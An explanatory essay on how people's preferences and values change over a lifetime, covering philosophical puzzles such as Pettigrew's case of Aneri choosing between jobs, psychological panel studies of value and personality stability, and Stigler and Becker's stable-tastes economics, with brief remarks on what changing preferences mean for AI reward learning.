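# Preference Change over a Lifetime and Transformative Experience

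## What does it mean for a person's preferences to change?

Preference change is a shift over time in what a person wants, values or likes. A child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer accountancy. Someone with little interest in children becomes a parent and soon puts the child above almost everything else. Psychologists study how such shifts happen, economists debate whether something more stable underlies them, and philosophers ask how people should choose when they expect their own values to change. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) gave an early statement of the philosophers' problem, that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept of it at another. The subject drew much wider attention after L. A. Paul's 2014 book on transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes these as experiences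 that change a person's core preferences and teach them what the experience is like in a way nothing else could.

The difficulty arises for any theory that represents what a person wants as a single ranking or a single set of numbers. These theories are standard, so it helps to understand their parts before asking what happens when the ranking changes.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Many economists have treated preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) treats them as states of mind that cause and explain choices. Preference change is easiest to understand on that view, since a person can come to want something different long before they have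 a chance to choose differently.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Decision theorists usually want the numbers to measure strength of preference too, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares the resulting scale to a thermometer. 20 °C is double 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale. Similarly, multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent. We can therefore say that one gap between outcomes is twice another, but not that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

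Most choices have uncertain results. Expected utility theory handles this by weighting the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up. Strohmaier and Messerli work through a university application. The applicant puts the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent, gives acceptance a utility of 20 and wasted effort a utility of −10, and counts not applying as 0:

EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

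Since 2 is more than 0, the theory recommends applying.

Computer scientists use a close relative of the utility function when they design systems that act over many steps. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores a single step: the system is in state s, takes action a, and ends up in state s′. The designer then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

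E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Here H is the number of steps, and the same R applies at every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when R stands for what a person wants, this assumes that the person wants the same things throughout.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the applicant now decides against applying. An outsider sees one changed decision, which could have several quite different explanations.

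The applicant may have learned that the chance of acceptance is 30 per cent. The sum then becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so staying at home is better, although both utilities are unchanged. In Strohmaier and Messerli's own example, a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets acquires a firm preference for the left-hand one on learning that it has won. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, someone buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities, and stops when they no longer believe this. In these examples, the person's aim (money or healthy teeth) stays the same while their beliefs about how to achieve it change.

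Circumstances may have changed. Pettigrew imagines a week in which £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday. Someone who would take the pounds on Monday and the dollars on Friday wants purchasing power on both days. Unlike in the lottery ticket case, they weren't misinformed on Monday; the exchange rate changed. Circumstances can include a person's own body. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety, perhaps because at ninety the rollercoaster makes them faint and tightens their chest.

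Or the applicant's tastes may have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's case is a shopper who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better, with no new facts about either. Changes of taste are real changes in what a person likes, but they seldom make a decision hard. Pettigrew enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream more at the end. Asked on Monday which tub a friend should deliver on Friday, he should obviously ask for the chocolate. His Monday self and his Friday self have different favourites and still agree about the order, because both want him to enjoy what he eats when he eats it. (That agreement is why Pettigrew himself files the case with the pounds and dollars: enjoyment is the constant aim, and only its source varies.)

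Changes in fundamental values are harder because that agreement is missing. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a pension scheme that offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. The decision is binding. He would like to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. The present Fernando thinks the money should go to charity; he does not see the gift as a means to some satisfaction that the older Fernando might get in another way. The two disagree about where the money should go, and no obvious further aim, such as enjoyment or purchasing power, would settle the matter.

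Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference of the person's, taken together with their beliefs, justifies or underlies it. If you keep asking someone why they prefer one thing to another, the answers eventually run out. Plenty of tastes are fundamental by this test (some people just like the smell of old books), so it does not by itself separate Fernando from the mustard buyer. It does separate both of them from the holder of the lottery ticket. It also shows that a change set off by information need not be of the lottery-ticket sort. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter reporting the death of someone they loved, and who afterwards no longer cares for company. The letter caused the change, but it contained no news about parties, and the loss of interest does not follow from the letter plus some deeper aim.

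In practice, the four explanations often apply together. A medical student who drops surgery for general practice may have learned about the hours, developed a bad back, stopped liking operating theatres and come to care more about knowing patients over many years. Expected utility calculations can also fail to distinguish the explanations. If the applicant's utility for acceptance drops from 20 to 10 while the odds stay at 40 per cent, the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and the applicant doesn't send the form, just as when the odds got worse.

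### Drift, choice and outside causes

Pettigrew sorts preference changes by how fast they happen, how long they last and what triggers them. Some have no particular trigger. For example, some people drift from the political left to the right as they age, which the playwright Alan Bennett called a "dreary safari", and others drift the other way. Some changes follow events the person didn't choose, such as a diagnosis of serious illness, a bereavement or a betrayal. Others follow the person's own decision to have a child, move to another country or take a particular job.

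Most of the preference changes philosophers worry about are long-lasting, but some, such as temptation, are short-lived. At one o'clock a person wants to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes later they want thirty, and by half past one they have returned to their original preference, with some regret. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran 2026) collects evidence on other short-term changes, including the effects of hunger and arousal on patience and attitudes to risk. It also reports that choosing can itself change preferences. People often come to think better of what they picked and worse of what they passed over, mostly when they had no strong view to begin with.

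The cause of a preference change matters to a decision because it determines whether the change will happen whatever the person chooses. Fernando will probably care more about his children's inheritance whether or not he signs the pension form, so he can treat his later values as a given when he decides. A person deciding whether to become a parent cannot do this, because the decision will at least partly determine the values they later use to judge it.

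In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) gives two cases in which a person's preferences depend on the life they choose. In one, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In the other, someone considering marriage will prefer being single if married and being married if single. Bykvist observes that we seem to need a vantage point from which to compare two lives before we can call one better, but in these cases the vantage point changes with the life.

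### Aneri's choice

The best example of the problem is one Pettigrew uses throughout his book. Aneri has been offered a job as a conservation officer with her local council and a place on a police training programme. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job mostly involves following protocols written by others but leaves some room for self-direction, while the police job leaves very little. If her values stay as they are, conservation will suit her and police work will frustrate her. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and Aneri knows that police training would probably lead her to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

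The figures below are illustrative and are not Pettigrew's. They treat the change as certain, to keep probabilities out of the way.

| | Conservation work | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| By Aneri's present values | 6 | 3 |
| By the values she would acquire in the police | 2 | 7 |

If she takes the conservation job, her values stay as they are.

Telling Aneri to maximise her utility does not settle which job she should take. The conservation job is better by her present values, 6 against 3, but the police job is better by the values she would acquire in the police, 7 against 2. Telling her to go by her later values does not help as it stands, because those values depend on which job she takes, and she would endorse whichever one she had chosen. Bykvist's fiddler has the same kind of problem. More information would not help either, since in this example she already knows exactly what each job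 is like and how she would change.

Scoring each job by the values she would have while doing it gives 6 for conservation and 7 for the police. These numbers come from different rows, so, as the thermometer comparison illustrates, the one-point difference is meaningful only if the rows share a scale. The lower row would represent the same preferences if both its figures were halved, to 1 and 3.5, but conservation would then score higher, 6 against 3.5. The shared scale is an assumption in this example, and a theory would need a justification for it.

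The instruction lacks a time index, which is the part of a definition of utility that specifies the time or times at which to read the person's preferences. There are five main candidates. A theory can use past preferences, as it might for Pettigrew's Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and has recently given up the idea for particle physics. It can use present preferences, which the person holds when choosing, or future preferences, which the person will hold when the consequences arrive. It can use a combination, such as a weighted average of the utilities at different times. Or it can use an endorsed trajectory, counting the values a person reaches through changes the person would approve of, under conditions the theory has to specify. Kanwal and Tran have something like this in mind when they ask that the course of a person's values be "reflectively endorsed".

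### Local and decision-making utility

To keep these candidates apart, Pettigrew distinguishes two meanings of "her utility function". Aneri's local utility is the utility function she has at a particular time. Her current one gives moderate weight to both conformity and self-direction, while the one she would have as an established police officer gives conformity much more weight. Her decision-making utility, which he also calls global, is the function she should use when she chooses. Each row of the table is a local utility. Her decision-making utility would be a third row, and the candidates are different ways of filling it in. Someone who thinks only present preferences count would copy the top row, 6 and 3, while someone who favours a combination would enter figures that may match neither existing row.

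One can reasonably ask whether the third row is needed, and Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing him on this. The objection is that Aneri's present utilities already reflect everything she cares about now, including how much she cares about the values of the police officer she might become. Any weight she gives those values would therefore already be in the top row, and the third row would add nothing.

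Pettigrew's answer depends on what utilities are. He accepts that the objection succeeds if they merely summarise a person's overall preferences between acts, but he holds that they describe real attitudes, which people consult to form those preferences. On that view, Aneri's moderate liking for conformity is a fact about her today, and a full description of her present likings does not settle how far to defer to a later self who likes conformity more. This view also fits how people in her position deliberate, since they can often say clearly what they value now and what they expect to value later, and still not know which to go by.

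## How much do people's values change, and do they foresee it?

Aneri's problem arises only if police work would make her value conformity more and she can foresee this change. Neither is obviously true. Many psychologists and political scientists have assumed that values form by early adulthood and then stay the same, which would make changes like hers rare. More recently, researchers have tested this assumption by asking the same adults about their values repeatedly, in one case over 26 years.

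Most of them use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for those close by), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones conflict. The two that matter most to Aneri, conformity and self-direction, are opposites in this sense. Researchers often merge the ten into four groups: conservation (security, conformity and tradition), openness to change (self-direction and stimulation, usually with hedonism), self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) and self-enhancement (power and achievement).

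Participants typically rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their life. Researchers then often subtract each person's average rating, because some people rate everything as important. The resulting scores measure relative importance, so if someone's score for conformity rises, their score for at least one other value must fall. These scores measure one of the things Aneri's utilities depend on, but they aren't a local utility function, because we can't tell from them how much she would like either job.

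### Values and age

A group's values can change in two ways, and either can happen without the other. The average can move, as it would if everyone came to care slightly more about security each year. People can also change rank, so that the most security-minded person in a group at 30 is near the middle at 50. Researchers report movements of the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average person to what used to be about the 58th percentile. Researchers measure changes in rank with a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their rank and 0 if people's old ranks don't help predict their new ones.

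On average, people's values change slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed surveys of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, conducted between 2008 and 2019. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction had no significant average trend, though for conformity and benevolence this was partly because increases among younger adults offset decreases among older adults. At these rates, the average for any of these values would shift by at most a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade.

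People's rankings relative to one another on each value change a good deal more. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 members of the same Dutch panel for 12 years. The rank-order correlation between the first and last surveys averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The correlation between each person's own ordering of nine values at the start and at the end averaged 0.61. It was 0.48 among Millennials and 0.64 among baby boomers, so the youngest adults rearranged their priorities most.

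A single survey can't separate change within a person from differences between generations. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people aged 18 to 75, hedonism is steadily lower at older ages. In the Dutch panel, however, Leijen and colleagues found no decline in hedonism within individuals, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a very slight rise. Both teams found that people born earlier valued hedonism less. For most other values, Leijen and colleagues attribute the age differences mainly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mainly to age. Statistics alone can't settle this disagreement, because a person's age follows from their year of birth and the year of the survey.

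Germans show a broadly similar pattern over longer periods. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to an average age of 46. Conservation, which includes regard for social order and politeness, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. That is a little under 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years, or again about 0.02 a year. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over the first ten years and then returned to 4.76, so surveys at only the start and end would have shown no change. In a representative sample of 19,566 Germans, conservation and self-transcendence also rose with age and self-enhancement fell, but openness to change declined overall.

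Personality traits describe how people typically behave and feel. They can change without a person's values changing, but the records of them are much larger than those of values. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These are net changes, and adding together the rises and falls in conscientiousness gives a total of 1.91 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and Zheng, 2022), found slightly smaller lifetime changes than previous reviews had, except for a larger rise in emotional stability.

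Traits seem to keep their rank order better than values do. In *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 for traits. These are well above the 0.44 for values, but some of the gap may come from the questionnaires. The Dutch value scales used by Smallenbroek and Stanciu have one to four items each, and short scales are less reliable.

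### Work, parenthood, conversion and illness

Unlike ageing, Aneri's change would follow from her own decision, so evidence about people entering jobs is more relevant to her. Bardi and colleagues (2014) followed people through three changes they had chosen: police training, a degree in psychology or business, and migration from Poland to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting early on. Values adapted to the setting most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed most. The police study compared English trainees before training and nine months later. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe it as evidence of self-selection, in which people who already held certain values were more likely to develop them further.

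Aneri would be an unusual recruit, because conservation work currently suits her better, whereas most people in such a study chose the police partly because it suited them. Their small changes are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to someone who joined with less suitable values. She might change more, because her values start further from those of other officers, or she might resist changing or leave.

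In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, medical students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, a large shift by the standards of this field, while conscientiousness fell by 0.25. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.56 across five traits. People change quickly at that time of life anyway, so we can't attribute the whole shift to medical training.

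The meta-analysis *Life events and personality change*, which covers 44 studies and 121,187 people, reports that life events have reliable but small average effects on personality, life satisfaction and self-esteem. The effects were larger and more consistent for work-related events than for love-related ones. Graduation, a first job, a new relationship, marriage and divorce had the strongest effects. But Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, call the evidence inconclusive and point to poor controls and inconsistent treatment of time in earlier work.

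An event can change most people even if its average effect is small. If divorce makes some people more outgoing and others more withdrawn, the changes cancel out in the average. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, looked for this kind of variation in 623 people, using personality ratings collected three times at two-year intervals, including ratings by up to three acquaintances per person. The effects depended on age, gender, how the person saw the event, how long ago it had happened and who did the rating. This is plausible, but testing so many conditions also makes chance findings more likely.

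Selection is again a difficulty with parenthood, the philosophers' favourite case. Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025), in *The motivational foundations of childbearing*, surveyed 1,122 childless Israelis aged 18 to 35. Those who placed more value on tradition and on caring for people close to them, and less on self-direction, had more positive attitudes to having children. A survey comparing parents with non-parents would therefore find different values even if having children changed nobody's values. Researchers need measurements from before and after the birth. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018), in *Value Change in Men and Women Entering Parenthood*, used such measurements and found that new mothers moved towards conservation values. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, note that when they began their study there was limited evidence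 that having children makes people more concerned about the environment, as it might if parents came to care more about the distant future.

Some changes in values last only as long as the circumstances that prompt them. Astronauts rated their values before, during and after their missions, and *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reports that power and hedonism rose and then declined, while benevolence fell and then recovered. Researchers who had surveyed the astronauts only in orbit could easily have mistaken these shifts for lasting changes.

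In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that converts' basic traits, such as extraversion and anxiety, change little, while their goals, attitudes and sense of identity can change profoundly. Population averages are nearly useless for detecting such changes. In the eight panels that Wright and colleagues combined, the importance of religion had the smallest total movement of the 32 characteristics they ranked, but a few people could still have converted dramatically, or gains and losses of faith could have offset each other.

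Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, proposed that seriously ill or disabled patients may rate their quality of life differently over time for three reasons: their standards have changed, their priorities have changed, or their idea of a good quality of life has changed. Someone who rates their life 7 out of 10 before losing the use of their legs and 7 again two years later may have adapted fully, or may now use "7" for a life they would once have rated 4. Only the change of priorities is clearly a change in values, and researchers can't distinguish it from the other two using a single rating.

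### Telling change from noise

Even without these complications, people give different answers when asked the same question twice. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people about Schwartz's ten values twice within minutes, during which presumably hardly anyone's values changed. One group of 101 ranked all ten values each time. Agreement between a person's two rankings averaged 0.47 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. More than half the time, a different value came first in the second ranking.

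The method made a large difference. Another group of 100 picked the most and least important value from a series of short lists, and their agreement averaged 0.69, or 0.82 when the wording stayed the same. When Liang and colleagues replaced the names of the values with examples (such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence), agreement under this method dropped to 0.41. Some apparent changes in values may therefore be changes in how people read the question.

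Noise should lower the correlation between surveys about as much after one year as after twelve, whereas lasting change should accumulate. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found an average rank-order correlation of 0.53 between the first two surveys, which were one year apart, and 0.44 over all 12 years, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 was present after one year.

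We can turn this into a rough estimate. Suppose the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by a constant for the reliability of the questionnaire:

observed correlation after t years = reliability × true correlation after t years

If people's real values barely changed in rank during the first year, dividing the 12-year correlation by the one-year correlation corrects for measurement error and gives a true 12-year correlation of about 0.83 (0.44 / 0.53). This is a rough estimate, and it treats real but short-lived shifts as measurement error. But I'd be surprised if the raw 0.44 were a better guide to how far values drift.

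The same caution applies to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's claim that about half of the variation in their data is within people. That half includes measurement error, and steady individual trends account for only about 1 to 2.5 per cent of the total variation.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable people's moral judgments are over days, and what unstable answers mean for AI systems that learn people's moral preferences. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The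 analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions.

Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. Response stability is the share of the time that a person gives their more common answer to a repeated pair:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the pair

Someone who sees a pair six times and picks patient A five times scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

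Model stability is about the pattern behind the answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the patients' features. They then gave the models from two sessions the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

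If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A low score could mean that the person had started to care more about, for example, dependent children and less about waiting time. It could also mean that they answered erratically, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will be erratic too. The two measures were closely related, with a correlation of 0.65.

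Model stability declined as the gap between sessions grew, as it should if some of the change is real, but the correlation was only −0.12. Response instability wasn't pure chance, since it was greater when people found a pair difficult and when they took more features into account. But we can't tell from this whether anyone's values had changed, because a person with fixed values would also waver over close choices.

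The effect on prediction was clearer. Predictive models made more errors for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 16 percentage points for models trained on each person's own answers and 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. For the unstable group, errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, and the increase was statistically significant in three of four tests. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been working out what they really thought, or getting tired. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend asking people for their reasons.

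None of this can show change over a lifetime, because those who finished all five sessions took about eight days on average. Slow change would be undetectable over such a short period, as personality traits illustrate. *personality over time a historic review* (2021) estimates from old and rather small samples that the rank-order correlation of traits is about 0.96 after one year. If that rate is constant, the correlation falls to about 0.65 after ten years, a substantial change in how people rank relative to one another. After two weeks it would be 0.96 raised to the power of 1/26, or about 0.998, and no questionnaire could detect the difference from 1. Short-term changes can't be extrapolated to longer periods either. If people's answers kept diverging at the pace of their first few repeated judgments, their values would be unrecognisable within a year or two, and the long panels show no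 such change.

### Do people see it coming?

The best-known evidence on foresight comes from *The End of History Illusion* (2013), in which Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described how their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how theirs would change in the next ten. The researchers compared people a decade apart in age, so that the predictions of 30-year-olds and the memories of 40-year-olds covered the same years of life. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. They seemed to think that they had changed a lot but would change little from then on.

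The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality by comparing their results with a panel that had measured Americans about ten years apart. The measured change was closer to what people remembered than to what people predicted. Wright and colleagues also note that people's impressions of how they have changed tend to agree with measured change. But measured change includes noise, which makes the change look larger than it is. People can appear to change within minutes, as the repeated rankings of values show.

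The method has a deeper problem that would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose 100 people rate the importance of security at 5. In ten years, half will rate it 6 and half 4, but nobody can tell who will be in which group. The best single forecast for each person is 5, meaning no change. Looking back, everyone will correctly report a change of one point. Predicted change is therefore smaller than remembered change, even though no one was under an illusion.

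This objection has less force against another of the experiments, with 170 people. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite musicians in ten years, but only $80 to see today the musicians they had liked best ten years ago. Not knowing how their tastes will change should, if anything, make people pay less for a future concert by a current favourite. The sample is small and musical tastes are very different from core values, but in this case people seem to have given too little thought to the possibility that their tastes would change.

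A better test would record people's predictions and later measure the same people, with enough repeated questions to estimate the noise. Wright and colleagues instead asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with the eight panels. People had a fair sense of which characteristics change more, and their ratings correlated at 0.59 with net change in the panels. But they underestimated change in all five personality traits relative to other characteristics, such as self-esteem and life satisfaction. The ratings ran from "not at all" to "a lot", so they can't show that people underestimated change in the traits in absolute terms. The questions were also about people in general, and Wright and colleagues point out that people generally expect others to change more than they will themselves. With well-being,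 by contrast, people do tend to expect their own future to be different.

Someone in Aneri's position may reasonably guess that she'll stay much the same, yet still have a serious chance of ending up with quite different values. To calculate expected utility, she needs the whole range of possibilities and their probabilities, and the event studies give her little help because they mostly report averages. She also can't rely simply on how momentous a decision feels. *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* (Hechtlinger et al., 2024) lists five features of transformative life decisions, such as emigration and divorce: a change of self, conflicting considerations, uncertainty about what the experience will be like, irreversibility and risk. A decision can rank high on the last four and leave a person's values much as they were.

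Asking people afterwards whether they chose well may tell us more. Piotrowski (2021), in *How Many Parents Regret Having Children and How It Is Linked to Their Personality and Health*, surveyed two national samples of more than a thousand Polish parents each. About 14 per cent in one and 11 per cent in the other said they would not have children if they could choose again. The true figures may be higher, since this is uncomfortable to admit. These results are evidence against the belief that parents always end up glad of their choice.

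Surveys that ask parents whether they would have children again are of limited use for deciding whether parenthood serves the values people had beforehand. Parents may say yes because they got what they always wanted, or because they have lost the standards they held at 25, by which their life would be a poor one. Regret is ambiguous as well, since it may come from changed values or from unchanged values combined with money troubles or a bad relationship. The surveys also can't show whether the same people would have been equally content without children. To separate these cases, researchers would have to record what people valued before the birth and judge the later life by both those values and the new ones.

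## Can every change be explained by fixed underlying preferences?

Some economists and philosophers hold that what a person ultimately wants stays the same from youth to old age, and only the ways of getting it change. If so, a person has a single utility function, which can be defined without a time index. Judging a life by both old and new values would then make no sense, because the two would not differ.

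### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They concede that nobody could prove directly that tastes are stable and shared, but defend the assumption on methodological grounds. They argue that it makes economists keep looking for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes, whereas appealing to changed tastes ends the search for an explanation.

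The prices in this theory include more than shop prices. People ultimately want "commodities", such as music appreciation or social distinction, rather than the things they buy. They produce these commodities for themselves from purchases, time and skill. A commodity's "shadow price" is what it costs the person to produce one more unit, and it can change even when all shop prices stay the same.

Their model of acquired taste starts from the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker keep the utility function fixed:

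U = U(M, Z)

M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation in period j depends on the time spent on music, t_j, and on the person's stock of musical skill, S_j. Skill in turn depends on past appreciation and on education, E_j:

M_j = M(t_j, S_j)

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

The shadow price of appreciation is then

π_j = w / MP_j − A_j

where w is the value of an hour, MP_j is the extra appreciation that another hour would produce, and A_j is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by adding to skill. As the end of life approaches, A_j falls towards zero, because little time remains in which to use the skill.

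Suppose an hour is worth £12, music appreciation equals hours times skill, and A_j is small enough to ignore. A novice with a skill of 1 pays £12 for a unit of appreciation. Years later, with a skill of 4, she pays £3, so she consumes more of it, just as she might buy more strawberries when they get cheaper. An observer would think she has come to love music, but her utility function hasn't changed. She may even spend less time listening. If her appreciation rises from one unit to three, she needs only three quarters of an hour instead of a full hour. Her listening time grows only if her appreciation more than quadruples, which requires her demand to be very responsive to price.

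Harmful addiction works the other way round. Heroin produces a commodity that Stigler and Becker call "euphoria", and past euphoria makes future euphoria harder to produce. Suppose one dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 2. Euphoria is now five times as expensive, and the user settles for 6 units instead of 10. But 6 units take three doses, so heroin use has tripled while euphoria has fallen. This happens only if demand for euphoria is fairly unresponsive to price, and Stigler and Becker conclude that unresponsive demand causes the addiction, not the reverse. They also predict from the model that a tax should do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good, but should considerably reduce their use of a beneficially addictive one.

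They extend this approach to advertising, which changes beliefs about what a product will provide, and to fashion, where people buy new clothes to satisfy an unchanging desire for distinction. They also argue that older people adapt less to a changed environment because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. That might help explain why the youngest adults in the Dutch panel rearranged their priorities most.

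The heroin example is also where the theory is most open to challenge. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin acts on the brain. If preferences are brain states, the drug could obviously alter them directly, and Stigler and Becker give no reason to think it doesn't. Pregnancy and growing up might affect preferences in the same way. Explaining heroin use without a change in taste also requires many assumptions, here including a stock of "euphoric capital" and a particular kind of demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the production functions that link goods to what people ultimately want are very difficult to determine. An economist who can choose these functions freely has almost as much room to invent explanations as one who can freely assume changes in taste.

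### The Unchanging Utility Solution

Stigler and Becker set out to explain behaviour, but a similar idea can serve as advice. According to what Pettigrew calls the Unchanging Utility Solution, a person should find what they value throughout their life and choose whatever provides the most of it over time.

In his ice cream case, that constant is pleasure in eating. Suppose he favours lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday, and the flavour he favours gives him 5 units of pleasure while the other gives him 3. Eating his favoured flavour each day gives him 10 units in total, and the reverse order gives him 6. Both weeks contain the same two tubs, and his desire for pleasure is equally strong throughout, but the first week is clearly better.

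The same reasoning works for Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety, if he lives that long, in return for paying in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. He should turn the offer down, because liking such rides now will not make the trip any more enjoyable then. Pettigrew's brother jokingly made the opposite mistake when he said he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because he would end up eating it, and he hates it.

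The solution works in these cases because the earlier and later selves share an aim. The younger Erik doesn't think that ninety-year-olds who dislike rollercoasters should ride them.

It is harder to say what Aneri values throughout her career. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting what she prefers or endorses at the time. This can look like a verbal trick, since what she endorses would still change, but it does yield a definite rule. Score each moment of a life by the preferences the person has at that moment, and add up the scores:

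u₁(m₁) + u₂(m₂) + … + u_n(m_n)

Here m₁ is what happens at the first moment and u₁ is the person's local utility function at that moment, and so on.

On the illustrative figures used earlier, this gives 6 for conservation work and 7 for police work, so the rule requires Aneri to join the police. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. The rule never uses the 3 that the present Aneri gives to police work. Even if she found the work abhorrent and gave it −100, the rule would still require her to join, as long as the training would lead her to give it 7. It is hard to see how she values anything now if she would accept any change of values for a slightly better fit. Ignoring Erik's present view of rollercoasters does no harm because he and his older self agree about what matters, whereas Aneri and the police officer she might become do not.

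Pettigrew objects that the rule gives her present values no weight. He does not want those values to settle the matter automatically, since that could keep people in whatever outlook they happen to have.

His other objection is that the rule gives too much weight to satisfaction in the moment. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have finished a book, though she won't much value the writing itself. From talking to other writers, she expects to stop caring about having written a novel once it is done. She will therefore never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule counts against the project. Yet it seems reasonable for her to spend those years working towards what she then values most, just as people work for things they know they won't live to see.

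The rule can accommodate Chinara if each self scores the whole life, L, instead of only its own moment:

u₁(L) + u₂(L) + … + u_n(L)

The selves who are writing the book can now give a high score to a life in which it is finished, even though they exist before then. Pettigrew accepts this version because it is one form of the view he defends. Dividing the sum by n gives an unweighted average of Chinara's local utilities. But this version no longer supports the claim that values never change, because the local utilities do change and only the decision-making utility built from them stays the same.

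### Tastes that people have yet to discover

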